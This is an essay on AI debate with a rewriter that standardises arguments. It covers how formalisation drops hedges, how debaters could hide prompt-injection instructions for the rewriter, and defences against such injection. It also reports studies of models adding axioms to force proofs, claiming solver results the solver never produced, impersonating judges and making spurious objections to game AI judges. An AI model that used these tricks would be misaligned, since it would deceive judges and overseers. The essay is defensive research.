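A reconstruction is written in ordinary sentences, so its premises can keep words such as "normally" and "probably". Formalisation usually cannot keep them, so even a careful and impartial rewriter will lose part of any argument that depends on them.

### First-order logic in brief

First-order logic is the most common choice for formalising arguments. Names stand for individuals, such as m for a patient called Maria. Predicates stand for properties and relations, so D(m) can mean that Maria takes a certain drug and F(m) that she recovers faster. The symbols ¬, ∧ and → mean "not", "and" and "if...then". ∀x means "for all x" and ∃x means "there exists an x". An "if...then" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second is false. The formula ∀x (D(x) → F(x)), "everyone who takes the drug recovers faster", is therefore false if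 even one person takes the drug and does not recover faster.

"Most patients on the drug recover faster" is weaker than that formula but stronger than ∃x (D(x) ∧ F(x)), which is true if even one patient on the drug recovers faster. Logicians have proved that no first-order formula built from D and F alone can express "most", because "most" compares the sizes of two groups and any given formula can only distinguish group sizes up to some fixed number. "Usually" has the same problem. "Probably" describes how well the evidence supports a claim, whereas F(m) is either true or false. A rewriter could add numbers and a function for probabilities, but it would then have to decide whether "usually" means more than 50% or more than 90% of the time, which the debater never specified.

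Textbooks translate "P unless Q" as ¬Q → P, which makes Q the only possible exception. The formula also leaves open what happens when Q is true, although the speaker usually means that P may then be false.

Exceptions are hard to translate into logic even in laws, which state them explicitly. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, had two models translate 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into logic, and tested the results by translating them back into English. Every repair method failed on 26 of the rules for at least one of the models. Exception clauses were one of four recurring causes of these failures. The English version restated the exception as a positive rule, and the next translation into logic reversed its meaning.

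### Conclusions that new information can overturn

In classical logic, which includes first-order logic, adding premises never removes a conclusion. If a set of premises Σ implies c, then Σ together with any further premises Σ′ also implies c:

if Σ ⊢ c, then Σ ∪ Σ′ ⊢ c.

In classical logic, a conclusion that follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Logicians call this property monotony, and everyday arguments often lack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) gives the example of inferring from wet streets that it has been raining, then withdrawing the inference on remembering that it is street-cleaning day and that the roofs are dry. Such an argument is defeasible, meaning that it supports its conclusion but further information can overturn it.

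Debate relies heavily on such arguments, because a debater often answers an opponent by adding a fact rather than denying one. Courts are similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart drew attention in 1949 to the exceptional circumstances that can defeat a legal claim. A judge must rule on the incomplete set of facts that the two parties choose to present, so a conclusion that looks sound after one party has spoken may no longer hold after the other replies.

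The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two ways to defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the conclusion in this case. For example, if a wall looks red, learning that a red light is shining on it undercuts the inference that the wall is red, but does not show that it is some other colour.

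Formalisation can make an undercutting reply useless. Suppose someone argues that a wall is red because it looks red, and the rewriter turns this into "everything that looks red is red; the wall looks red; therefore the wall is red." The opponent replies that a red lamp is shining on the wall. This contradicts neither premise, since the wall may be red anyway, and a proof checker still accepts the proof. To defeat the formal argument, the opponent would have to find something that looks red but isn't, which may have nothing to do with this wall.

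The formalised case against Fiona, with its rule that anyone who was in the bedroom took the necklace, has a similar flaw. If the opponent shows that Tom was in the bedroom too, a reader of the original argument becomes less sure that Fiona is the thief. In the formal version, the new fact implies that Tom also took the necklace, and the proof against Fiona stands. If the opponent instead asserts that Fiona did not take it, and the rewriter puts both debaters' claims into one set of premises, the set is inconsistent, and classical logic can then prove any statement from it.

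### One sentence about a drug

Suppose the question is whether a hospital should adopt a drug, and a debater in favour writes:

> Patients on this drug usually recover faster, unless they have kidney disease.

Let K(x) mean that x has kidney disease. The natural formalisation is a universal rule:

> ∀x ((D(x) ∧ ¬K(x)) → F(x))

The opponent then finds Omar, who has healthy kidneys and took the drug but recovered no faster than he would have without it. His case refutes the rule, which allows no exceptions among patients with healthy kidneys. The debater's sentence can still be true, for example if 80 of every 100 such patients recover faster and Omar is one of the other 20. A judge who reads the original sentence should give his case little weight, but a judge who reads the formula should conclude that the debater was wrong.

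The debater cannot avoid this by listing exceptions in advance. Koons, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry on defeasible reasoning, points out that the list would be very long and would still omit cases nobody has met or imagined.

Default logic, which the computer scientist Ray Reiter introduced in 1980, handles the sentence better. It adds rules that apply as long as nothing known rules them out. The debater's sentence becomes:

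> D(x) : ¬K(x) ∧ F(x) / F(x)

The part before the colon is what someone must establish, the part between the colon and the slash is what must be consistent with everything known, and the part after the slash is the conclusion. The rule means that if a patient takes this drug, and nothing established so far rules out that the patient has healthy kidneys and recovers faster, we conclude that the patient recovers faster. Omar's case now blocks the conclusion only for Omar. If the opponent shows that Maria has kidney disease, the conclusion is blocked for her too.

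This accuracy makes the rule harder for the judge to read. The English version takes 28 words where the debater used 12, and the symbols are even harder for anyone without training. The rule also omits how often patients benefit, so it would look the same for a drug that helped 51% of them and one that helped 99%.

The judge would also need to know what happens when two default rules conflict. Suppose the opponent writes, "Patients over 80 usually recover no faster," and the debate turns to Anna, who is 85, takes the drug and has healthy kidneys. One rule implies that she recovers faster and the other implies that she doesn't. A system with a sceptical policy draws neither conclusion, while one with a credulous policy treats each as a conclusion that a reasonable person could hold. The result can change if the rewriter expands the opponent's sentence to "Patients over 80 on this drug usually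 recover no faster." Many systems let a more specific rule override a more general one, so the opponent would now win the point because of three words the rewriter added, though the opponent may well have meant them.

### What Toulmin would keep

The classic account of what such a translation should preserve comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose book *The Uses of Argument* appeared in 1958. Toulmin thought that the standard division into premises and conclusion hides differences between the parts of an argument. In his scheme, grounds support a claim by way of a warrant, a general rule that licenses the step. A qualifier, such as "presumably", indicates how strongly the grounds support the claim. A rebuttal names the circumstances in which the warrant would not apply. (A sixth part, backing, supports the warrant itself.)

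The table applies this scheme to an argument that Maria will recover faster, and compares the two formal versions.

| Part | In the argument | Universal rule | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Maria takes the drug | Kept | Kept |
| Warrant | Patients on the drug recover faster | Becomes exceptionless | Kept as a rule with exceptions |
| Qualifier | Usually | Lost | Survives only as a readiness to withdraw the claim |
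| Rebuttal | Unless she has kidney disease | The debater must prove that she does not have it | The opponent must show that she has it |
| Claim | Maria will recover faster | Proved, if her kidneys are healthy | Accepted for now |

The entries for the rebuttal matter most when nobody knows whether Maria has kidney disease. The universal rule applies only to patients with healthy kidneys, so the debater cannot use it to reach the conclusion. With the default rule, the debater can reach the conclusion easily. The designers' choice of logic therefore also determines who bears the burden of proof.

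A rewriter could instead give the judge Toulmin's parts in plain English, keeping "usually" and "unless she has kidney disease" under their own headings. This would be easier to read than either formula, but a proof checker could not process it.

Formalisation is better suited to claims that allow no exceptions, such as statements in mathematics or about what a computer program does. A single counterexample should defeat a debater who makes such a claim.

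### When a dropped hedge looks like a proof

A universal rule can also help the debater. Suppose the evidence for the drug is one small trial, and the debater writes, "The drug may speed recovery, so Maria may recover faster." The rewriter produces:

> ∀x (D(x) → F(x))
> D(m)
> Therefore F(m)

A proof checker accepts this, so the judge sees a proof of something the debater only suggested was possible. The opponent could fairly answer the original argument by saying that one small trial is weak evidence, but the same reply to the formal version seems to avoid the argument. This kind of mistranslation hurt the debater in Omar's case because the opponent had a counterexample ready. Here the opponent has none, so the debater benefits.

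Models often broaden claims in this way when they summarise research. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, collected 4,900 summaries from ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. Peters and Chin-Yee checked whether each text contained any of three kinds of broad conclusion:

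- a generic, which describes a whole category without a quantifier, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a finding in the present tense, such as "is associated" where the source had "was associated"
- a recommendation, where the source only described a result

In one example, the source reported that the diabetes drug dulaglutide, at two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the doses and the 26-week period.

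The odds of a broad conclusion were about twice as high in the summaries as in the original abstracts. For DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, the share of texts with a broad conclusion rose by 26 to 73 percentage points, depending on the model and the prompt. With the simplest prompt, 89 of Llama's 100 summaries of medical abstracts contained one, compared with 20 of the abstracts. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts.

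Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries of the same articles that experts had written for a medical digest. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion (95% interval 3.06 to 7.70). If half of the experts' summaries contained one, for instance, that would correspond to 83% of the models' summaries, not 4.85 times as many.

Telling models not to introduce inaccuracies raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.9, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Designers should therefore test an instruction such as "be accurate" before they rely on it. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero was associated with 76% lower odds of a broad conclusion than setting it to 0.7.

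These were summaries rather than full rewrites, and some of the changes that Peters and Chin-Yee counted, such as a switch from "was" to "is", are so mild that many readers would hardly notice them. But formalisation makes these changes more serious. Basic first-order logic has no tenses, so "patients in the trial recovered faster" easily becomes a timeless rule unless the rewriter adds times to its predicates. A generic such as "children like sweets" can refer to some, most or all children, and a rewriter has to choose. If the rewriter paraphrases "72% of patients improved" as "patients improve", and then formalises the paraphrase with ∀, two fairly natural steps have changed the claim from 72% of patients to all of them.

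Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on models released in 2026. The nearest follow-up, *Generics in science communication* (2026), compared how people and models interpret generics. The models rated scientific conclusions and generics more highly than either laypeople or scientists did. ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the human participants clearly disliked them. These results suggest that models may still tend to overgeneralise, but rating a sentence differs from rewriting one. GPT-6 Astra tends to soften claims when it paraphrases, so current models may not all err in the direction that Peters and Chin-Yee found.

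### Premises that appear during translation

A rewriter can also add premises while formalising. Amrollahi and colleagues note that models introduce axioms (basic assumptions) absent from the source when they formalise legal texts. They cite *Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026), which tested five models on clauses from real non-disclosure agreements. Each model translated a clause and a statement about it into first-order logic, and the Z3 solver checked whether the clause implied the statement, contradicted it or did neither.

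In one case, the clause required either party to return materials within a certain number of days if the other requested it. The statement was that the recipient might keep some confidential information afterwards. The formalisation added axioms about permissions, return obligations and duties that survive the agreement, none of which the clause supported. Wang and colleagues describe such errors as prevalent but give no rate. They may have encouraged the additions by instructing the models to write out assumptions from the legal context as logical statements. But a rewriter that formalises debates would probably need a similar instruction, because the conclusions of ordinary arguments rarely follow from the stated premises alone.

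Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, measured how often models add axioms to complete a proof. They gave 303 logic problems in English to GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which had to translate them into Lean, a language with a built-in proof checker, and prove them there. When a model did both jobs in one pass, they found no systematic cheating. Even when told which answer to prove, the model usually reported failure rather than forcing a proof.

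Kim and colleagues got worse results when they split the work into two stages and told the model not to change the axioms between them. GPT-5 still added axioms in 107 of 909 runs, or about 12%. In 59 of the 105 cases they examined, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. The additions tended to follow failed attempts at a proof, so designers should be wary of asking a rewriter to try again until its argument passes, as the reconstruction systems AAR and GAAR do. Designers can catch this particular change by comparing the axioms before and after the proof.

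DeepSeek-R1 rarely changed its axioms, but it sometimes mistranslated a premise, an error that checking for changed axioms cannot reveal. One problem stated that the United States had won the most medals in Tokyo, and asked whether it had won the most at the last summer Olympics. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as a statement about the last summer Olympics, so the premise and the conclusion became the same formula. The answer was correct, but the translation left out the step that identified the Tokyo games as the last summer Olympics. In a debate, an opponent who disputed that step would seem to be attacking something the debater had never relied on.

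### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof checker leaves the judge to decide whether the premises are true, and it cannot tell whether they came from the debater. "Maria recovers faster, therefore Maria recovers faster" is a valid argument, so it would pass the check. The repetition is easy to spot in that sentence but much harder to spot among eight premises written in symbols.

Small changes in meaning can also pass a checker. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali, 2026) gives the example of a sentence describing what happens when a program inserts an item at a valid position in a list. One candidate formalisation requires the position to be less than the length of the list, when it should be less than or equal to the length. The formula is well formed, but it leaves out insertion at the end of the list.

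*ITPEVAL* (Wu, George and Anandkumar, 2026) gives some idea of how many translation errors a checker can miss. Models translated statements of mathematics problems from other formal languages into Lean, which accepted 322 of the translations as well formed. An automatic search proved only 174 of these (54%) equivalent to the reference version. The search was limited, so some of the others may also be correct. Debaters write in ordinary language, which is less precise than the formal statements in this test.

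A judge who sees the word "verified" next to an argument may think it covers the whole argument. Wang and colleagues warn that people may rely too heavily on symbolic output because it looks formal. They also found that models asked to run the solver and report its answer sometimes reported results the solver had not produced. In 15.3% of cases for GPT-OSS-120B and 52.5% for Qwen2.5-72B (28.6% excluding invalid inputs), the model gave a definite answer where the real solver found neither implication nor contradiction. Any "verified" label should therefore come from the solver itself.

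Even an accurate label can favour a debater who overclaims over an honest one. Suppose the honest debater argues that Maria takes the drug and that patients on it usually recover faster, so she probably will too. The opponent replies, "No drug has ever sped up recovery from this illness, so this one won't help Maria." The opponent's argument is easy to formalise and passes the check, although its premise is false. The honest argument fails the check if the rewriter keeps "usually" instead of changing it to "always". Pressure to produce valid arguments could therefore lead the rewriter to remove the honest debater's hedges.

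Reasonable inferences can fail a strict logical test. When Wang and colleagues relabelled their contract examples by the standards of formal logic, 89 that had counted as implications or contradictions became neither, while only 18 moved the other way. One clause, for instance, allowed the recipient to use information only for the purpose the other party had disclosed it for. It does not strictly follow that the recipient may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement may not state that purpose.

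For such cases, Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would settle the question, and that a lawyer decide whether to accept them. A debate could use the same method. The system would show the judge that the argument about Maria depends on her being a typical patient, instead of marking it as invalid, and the debaters could argue about whether she is.

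## Instructions to the rewriter hidden in a debater's text

A debater can address part of its text to the rewriter instead of the judge, asking for a stronger version of its own case or a weaker version of its opponent's. This is prompt injection, an attack in which someone puts instructions into text that a language model should only process, and the model follows them.

### One channel for the task and the text

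A language model receives its task and its material as a single sequence of text. The rewriter's input might be the designers' instruction to put an argument into plain English, followed by the debater's text. The model has no built-in way to distinguish the two.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this kind of attack, called prompt injection, with an older one called SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field for ordinary data, such as the name box on a website, and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats the data as a command. Language models have no such separation, because they only predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text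 so far. David C thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is, and advises designers to limit the damage a misled model can do.

In a typical example, an employer asks a model to score CVs, and one applicant uses invisible text in their CV to tell the model to approve the application. The applicant can do this without access to the employer's system.

### Why the judge sees nothing wrong

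A rewriter is badly exposed to hidden instructions because it must read everything the debaters write, and each debater has a direct interest in the result. Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" when an outsider tricks it into using its special powers. The rewriter could become one because it has the power to decide what the judge reads.

The harm is hard for judges to see because the rewriter removes the instruction. Suppose the debater accusing Fiona adds a sentence asking the rewriter to describe her alibi as unconfirmed. A judge reading the original would notice the request and probably hold it against the debater. But a rewriter that follows the request also leaves it out, because it is not part of the argument, and the judge reads a neutral-sounding text that describes the alibi as unconfirmed. If the rewriter ignores the request but still deletes it, the judge never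 learns that the debater tried to cheat. Designers should therefore have the rewriter report such requests.

An honest debater may quote a web page in which someone else has planted an instruction to the rewriter, so an instruction in a debater's text does not prove that the debater wrote it.

### Hidden instructions to AI reviewers

Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, found 18 manuscripts on arXiv containing instructions to AI reviewers, hidden in white text or in letters too small for people to notice. In ten manuscripts, the instructions were to give a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three listed strengths to emphasise and trivial weaknesses to mention, such as figure formatting. A debater could similarly hide an instruction telling the rewriter to present the opponent's best objection as minor.

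The count is a minimum, because Lin searched for known phrases and authors may have removed other instructions before posting their papers. It is less clear how well the instructions worked. Lin cites earlier research in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99, but in Lin's own informal test, hidden instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. Hidden instructions may work less well when the task is precise, which would make a rewriter told to "list the premises" harder to manipulate than a reviewer told to "review this paper". But attackers can also refine their instructions over repeated attempts, as in an attack described in *ChatGPT* (2025), another paper on AI-assisted peer review.

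### Commands and nudges

The instructions Lin found were plain commands. A debater can also influence the rewriter without commands, for example by describing its own argument as the settled view and its opponent's as a fringe objection, or by offering a flattering summary for the rewriter to copy. Lang (2026) reports in *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* that OpenAI has come to see prompt injection as similar to social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security.

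Designers cannot simply ban nudges, because many of them are legitimate claims. Suppose a debater writes:

> Most engineers agree that the bridge was safe in June. The cracks probably formed later.

If most engineers do agree, the judge should know. The rewriter does damage when it acts on the first sentence instead of passing it on, and writes only "The cracks formed later." This omits both the hedge and the claim about engineers, so if the opponent shows that most engineers disagree, the judge will not see why it matters.

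A faithful rewriter would keep the claim about engineers as a premise that the opponent can dispute. It should report a command instead of following it. A filter can look for commands in the debater's text alone, but designers have to compare the original with the rewrite to find out whether a nudge worked. They could also give the rewriter the same argument with and without the nudge, and check whether it rewrites the other claims differently.

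### Resistance in recent models

Recent models resist known attacks much better than their predecessors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that resistance to malicious instructions in third-party content rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so failures fell from about 1 in 27 to 1 in 480. The security company Gray Swan built another test from attacks that worked on several models in public competitions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports that these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time on the first try and 1.0% within 15 tries. On a nearly identical set, OpenAI reports 8.5% within 15 tries for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

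Anthropic warns that a fixed set of attacks can give a false sense of security, because a model may resist familiar attacks and fail against new ones. So it also used an automated attacker from Gray Swan, trained on the same 40 coding scenarios as the test. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the results for Claude Fable 5.1 with and without probes, which are extra checks for injected instructions, run before the model acts.

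| Attacker | Probes | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Original | On | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Stronger | Off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Stronger | On | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Without probes, the stronger attacker succeeded only when an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request. Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5.1 when a safety filter flags a request that seems to involve hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. Designers therefore need to know which model produces each rewrite, especially in debates about computer security.

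Repeated attempts make an attack much more likely to succeed. With probes on, the stronger attacker failed about seven times out of eight, but it eventually succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios. Anthropic considers these conditions unusually favourable to the attacker, because real attackers can rarely practise on their exact target or try so many times. But a debater in training can do both if the rewriter stays the same, and it may also learn exploits that contain no instructions. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security company PromptArmor, also reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider.

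These tests mostly count harmful actions, such as stealing data or making unauthorised payments, and none of them measures rewriting. A model that refuses to send private messages to a stranger may still delete "probably" from a debater's argument because the surrounding text sounds confident. The figures are therefore much better evidence about whether models follow commands than about whether a text's wording subtly influences how they rewrite it.

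### Limiting what an instruction can do

The simplest defence is to put each debater's text between special markers and tell the rewriter to treat it as data, not as instructions. David C notes that marking makes injection harder but does not stop it. A debater might imitate the closing marker so that the rest of its text appears to come from the designers, and Lin warns that attacks work better when they imitate a model's own formatting. Designers can make the markers harder to imitate by choosing random ones for each debate. But marking does little against nudges, because a rewriter can correctly treat "this is the settled view" as part of the argument and still be influenced by it.

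Blocking known phrases is a weaker defence, because an attacker can always reword a command. It could also stop an honest debater from quoting a suspicious email as evidence.

Designers can also restrict the rewriter's output to a fixed structure. They could require a list of premises and a conclusion, with the exact source passage beside each premise the debater stated and a label on each premise the rewriter supplied. An ordinary program can then reject any rewrite that has extra fields or cites a passage the debater never wrote. This prevents the rewriter from adding a separate comment to the judge about which side is stronger. However, the rewriter can still drop the word "probably" from a debater's claim that Fiona probably took the necklace, or leave out a premise altogether.

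Rewriting each turn in its own session gives the other debater stronger protection. David C recommends a rule that came out of an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. The rewriter should therefore be able to write only Alice's argument while it works on her turn. With separate sessions, an instruction from Alice cannot alter Bob's argument, because the session that rewrites his argument never receives her text.

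Alice can still influence the rewrite of her own argument. This can do harm, even though she could have written whatever she liked, because Bob answers her original. If she gives him a weak argument to attack and gets the rewriter to show the judge a stronger one, his reply won't address the argument the judge reads.

Separate sessions also make some turns hard to understand. If Bob writes, "That can't be right, because she had no key," the rewriter can't interpret his reply without Alice's claim. Giving it her original turn would bring back the risk of hidden instructions, as would a quotation from her in Bob's reply. Designers could instead supply the standardised version of her turn, which is safer but could still contain an instruction that the rewriting didn't remove.

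Keeping the raw text lets designers investigate afterwards. David C suggests logging a model's full input and output, and notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed attempts can give an early warning. But a log alone doesn't prevent an attack, and if designers immediately use the verdict for training, the debater receives its reward before anyone reads the log. Designers should therefore check a debate before training on its verdict.

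Designers could also hide harmless instructions in copies of real debate turns and measure how often the instructions change the rewrite. Lin suggests that journals hide similar instructions in manuscripts to detect reviewers who use AI without permission.

### Letting the opponent read the text

Debate has a further defence, because a capable opponent already reads every turn and has a strong incentive to expose attempts to cheat. Most other uses of language models lack this defence. Job applicants don't see their rivals' CVs, and a reviewer who uploads a manuscript has little reason to search it for white text.

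The opponent can deter attacks without catching all of them, because it can report failed attempts as well as successful ones. Let w be a debater's chance of winning without an injection, v its chance if an injection works, s the chance that it works, and d the chance that the opponent catches the attempt. If the debater loses whenever the opponent catches it, and failed attempts are as easy to catch as successful ones, cheating pays only when

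(1 − d)[sv + (1 − s)w] > w.

Suppose w is 30%, v is 80% and injections work 10% of the time. Cheating then helps the debater only if the opponent catches fewer than about 14% of attempts. If injections work only 0.1% of the time, catching about 0.2% of attempts is enough to remove the advantage. If they always work, the opponent has to catch 62.5%. The better the rewriter resists injections, the smaller the share of attempts the opponent has to catch to deter cheating.

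The opponent needs to see exactly the text that the rewriter receives. For manuscripts, Lin recommends comparing the text that a program extracts from a file with the text visible on the page. Plain text can also contain invisible characters, so designers should remove these before anyone reads the turn. The opponent should see the rewrite too, because the original may not show whether a hidden instruction had any effect.

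Debaters also need a way to complain to the judge without going through the rewriter. Otherwise, a rewriter that has followed Alice's instruction could soften or omit Bob's complaint about it. A formal objection procedure could allow this, but it would also have to handle false accusations. A person can easily confirm that a sentence contains a command to the rewriter, but may find it much harder to decide whether "most engineers agree" is an argument or an attempt at manipulation.

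The opponent is usually a language model too, so it has the same weakness as the rewriter. Alice could instruct Bob in her text to concede, or to overlook the sentence addressed to the rewriter. If Bob and the rewriter are copies of the same model, text that misleads one may well mislead the other. Designers could reduce this risk by using a different model as the rewriter and having people read a random sample of the original turns.

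## Debaters that learn to exploit a fixed rewriter

If a debater's reward depends on the verdict, training can lead it to ordinary-looking wording that the rewriter happens to make more convincing. The debater can therefore exploit the rewriter without using hidden instructions.

### How training finds a rewriter's weaknesses

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward function is the rule that produces the scores, and reward hacking means exploiting flaws in that rule.

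In a standardised debate, the score comes from the verdict H(q, R(a), R(b)), so the reward depends on the rewriter R as well as the judge. Suppose the debater accusing Fiona writes eight versions of its argument and two of them win. Both say that she "could well have gone" into the bedroom, which the rewriter shortens to "went". If a win scores 1 and a loss 0, the average score is 0.25. A common training method compares each attempt with the average, so it makes the two winning versions more likely and the other six less likely. The score does not show whether a version won because it was right, because the judge liked it or because the rewriter strengthened it. After enough training, "could well have gone" may appear in most of the debater's arguments, even though the debater has no plan to mislead anyone.

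Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied which weakness in an AI judge a model exploits first during training. They trained a small model on maths questions, using AI judges that compared its answers with a reference answer. Some AI judges accepted a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. For each pattern like this, the researchers multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the AI judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the model first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the AI judge accepted most often was exploited first in only six of those runs. The model almost never produced these patterns by itself, so the researchers had planted them in its earlier training data.

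If the same holds for rewriters, debaters will not necessarily exploit the worst distortion first. Suppose each training step includes 1,000 turns. An odd phrase that makes the rewriter invent a fact wins 90% of the time, but debaters write it only once in 100,000 turns, so it produces 0.009 wins per step. "Could well have" appears in 5% of turns and produces an undeserved win in 4% of those, or two wins per step. Training will probably reinforce "could well have" first. Designers could estimate wins per step before training by sampling the debaters' turns and checking what the rewriter does to them. The estimates would not cover later stages of training, because Lyu and colleagues found that a pattern the AI judge accepted more often sometimes replaced the first one.

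### Training against a frozen AI judge

The closest evidence comes from models trained against a frozen AI judge, which does not change while the other model learns. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking*, trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems. (This is not the Wang who tested contract clauses.) The AI judges saw each problem and solution but no reference answer, and no opponent pointed out mistakes. The table shows results for the smaller model (half a billion parameters) over 150 training steps.

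| AI judge | Answers the AI judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 60% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| OLMo-2, 7 billion | 59% → 94% | 33% → 21% |

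Acceptance rose under every AI judge, while accuracy stayed flat or fell. Within each family, the larger AI judge resisted better, but three AI judges of similar size from different families ended at 58%, 88% and 94%. Across 12 combinations of model and AI judge, those that better distinguished right answers from wrong ones before training accepted fewer wrong answers later (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14).

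The strongest AI judge, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, still made plain mistakes. One problem asked how many pictures three children drew in total. The larger model correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 but added these to get 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

Wang also repeated the training, this time rewarding correct answers. The larger model's accuracy then rose by 5.4 percentage points, so the AI judge's verdicts had held it back. The smaller model showed no clear gain, but it did not collapse as it had under the weaker AI judges.

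### What an opponent changes

An opponent could have pointed out that addition error in one sentence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether having an opponent protects a frozen AI judge. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The trained model played both Alice, who solved a problem, and Bob, who criticised her solution. The judge voted eight times, and Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, with the rest going to Bob. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that rewarded Alice directly for answering correctly.

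Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with the AI judge alone and 77.3% with verified answers as the reward. Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the AI judge alone and verified answers. The gain is only two percentage points, but accuracy also stayed near its peak under debate, whereas without Bob it fell as training continued. This stability is useful because designers who lack correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

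The AI judge's verdicts also stayed accurate for much longer under debate. Without Bob, Alice learned to insert comments that impersonated the AI judge or an opponent, and was doing so in about 90% of her answers by 30% of the way through training. The AI judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

Gould, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, saw a similar benefit without training. When an AI judge chose the best of up to 20 answers, the win rate rose and accuracy fell. Adding a critic removed this effect, although the test had only ten coding questions.

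But an opponent can exploit the AI judge too. In early experiments by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, Bob's criticisms grew much longer and he soon won almost every debate, because the AI judge favoured length. Accuracy collapsed, according to the team's post about *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. The researchers stopped this by limiting Bob to 50, 100 or 150 words and reducing his reward when he exceeded the limit. They warn that such limits can prevent Bob from explaining a subtle error clearly, but did not measure how much this reduced accuracy. The limits also did not prevent other tricks, such as using bold type and capitals or insisting that the AI judge had to reject Alice's "irrefutable" mistakes.

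One prompt told Bob to act as an "Honest Broker" and confirm correct solutions, while another told him to find the strongest case against Alice. After training, he behaved the same way under both prompts. An instruction not to exploit the rewriter would probably fail in the same way if doing so won debates.

In *Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking*, Wells, Velja and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to debate competition maths before a weaker AI judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The critic learned to win with spurious objections, calling every solution inadequate in harsh, emotional language. In four-turn debates, it first agreed that the solution seemed correct, then attacked it in the last turn, when the other debater could no longer reply. The AI judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

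The solutions still kept getting more accurate. One possible reason, based on a remark in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, is that accepting a wrong answer teaches a model that bad reasoning works, whereas rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. This is somewhat reassuring if the designers want a better solver and discard the debate afterwards, but much less so if they need the verdict itself, as when a judge has to choose between two answers. Wells and colleagues present their results as an illustration from a single random seed. They suggest penalising objections that the other debater shows to be spurious, or having both debaters submit their final statements at the same time, but they do not know whether these fixes would just lead to subtler failures.

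### What a rewriter would add

None of these experiments included a rewriter or human judges, so they can only suggest what would happen in a standardised debate.

A rewriter that reconstructs arguments would delete several of the tricks that worked, such as bold type, capitals and claims to be the judge, because none of them is a premise. It could also replace the word limit. Bob could write 600 words about a subtle error without having his explanation cut short, and the judge would read only the premises that matter, provided the rewriter chose the right ones.

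Bob would then have a reason to learn how the rewriter chooses which claims to keep. If it keeps them all, he can still win by length, because twenty weak objections become twenty numbered premises. If it keeps only the five it rates most important, training will favour wording that raises an objection's rating. A spurious objection would also survive any honest rewriting. For example, "The proof is WORTHLESS because step 4 is unjustified" becomes "Step 4 is unjustified", which removes the shouting that might have made a judge distrust the objection.

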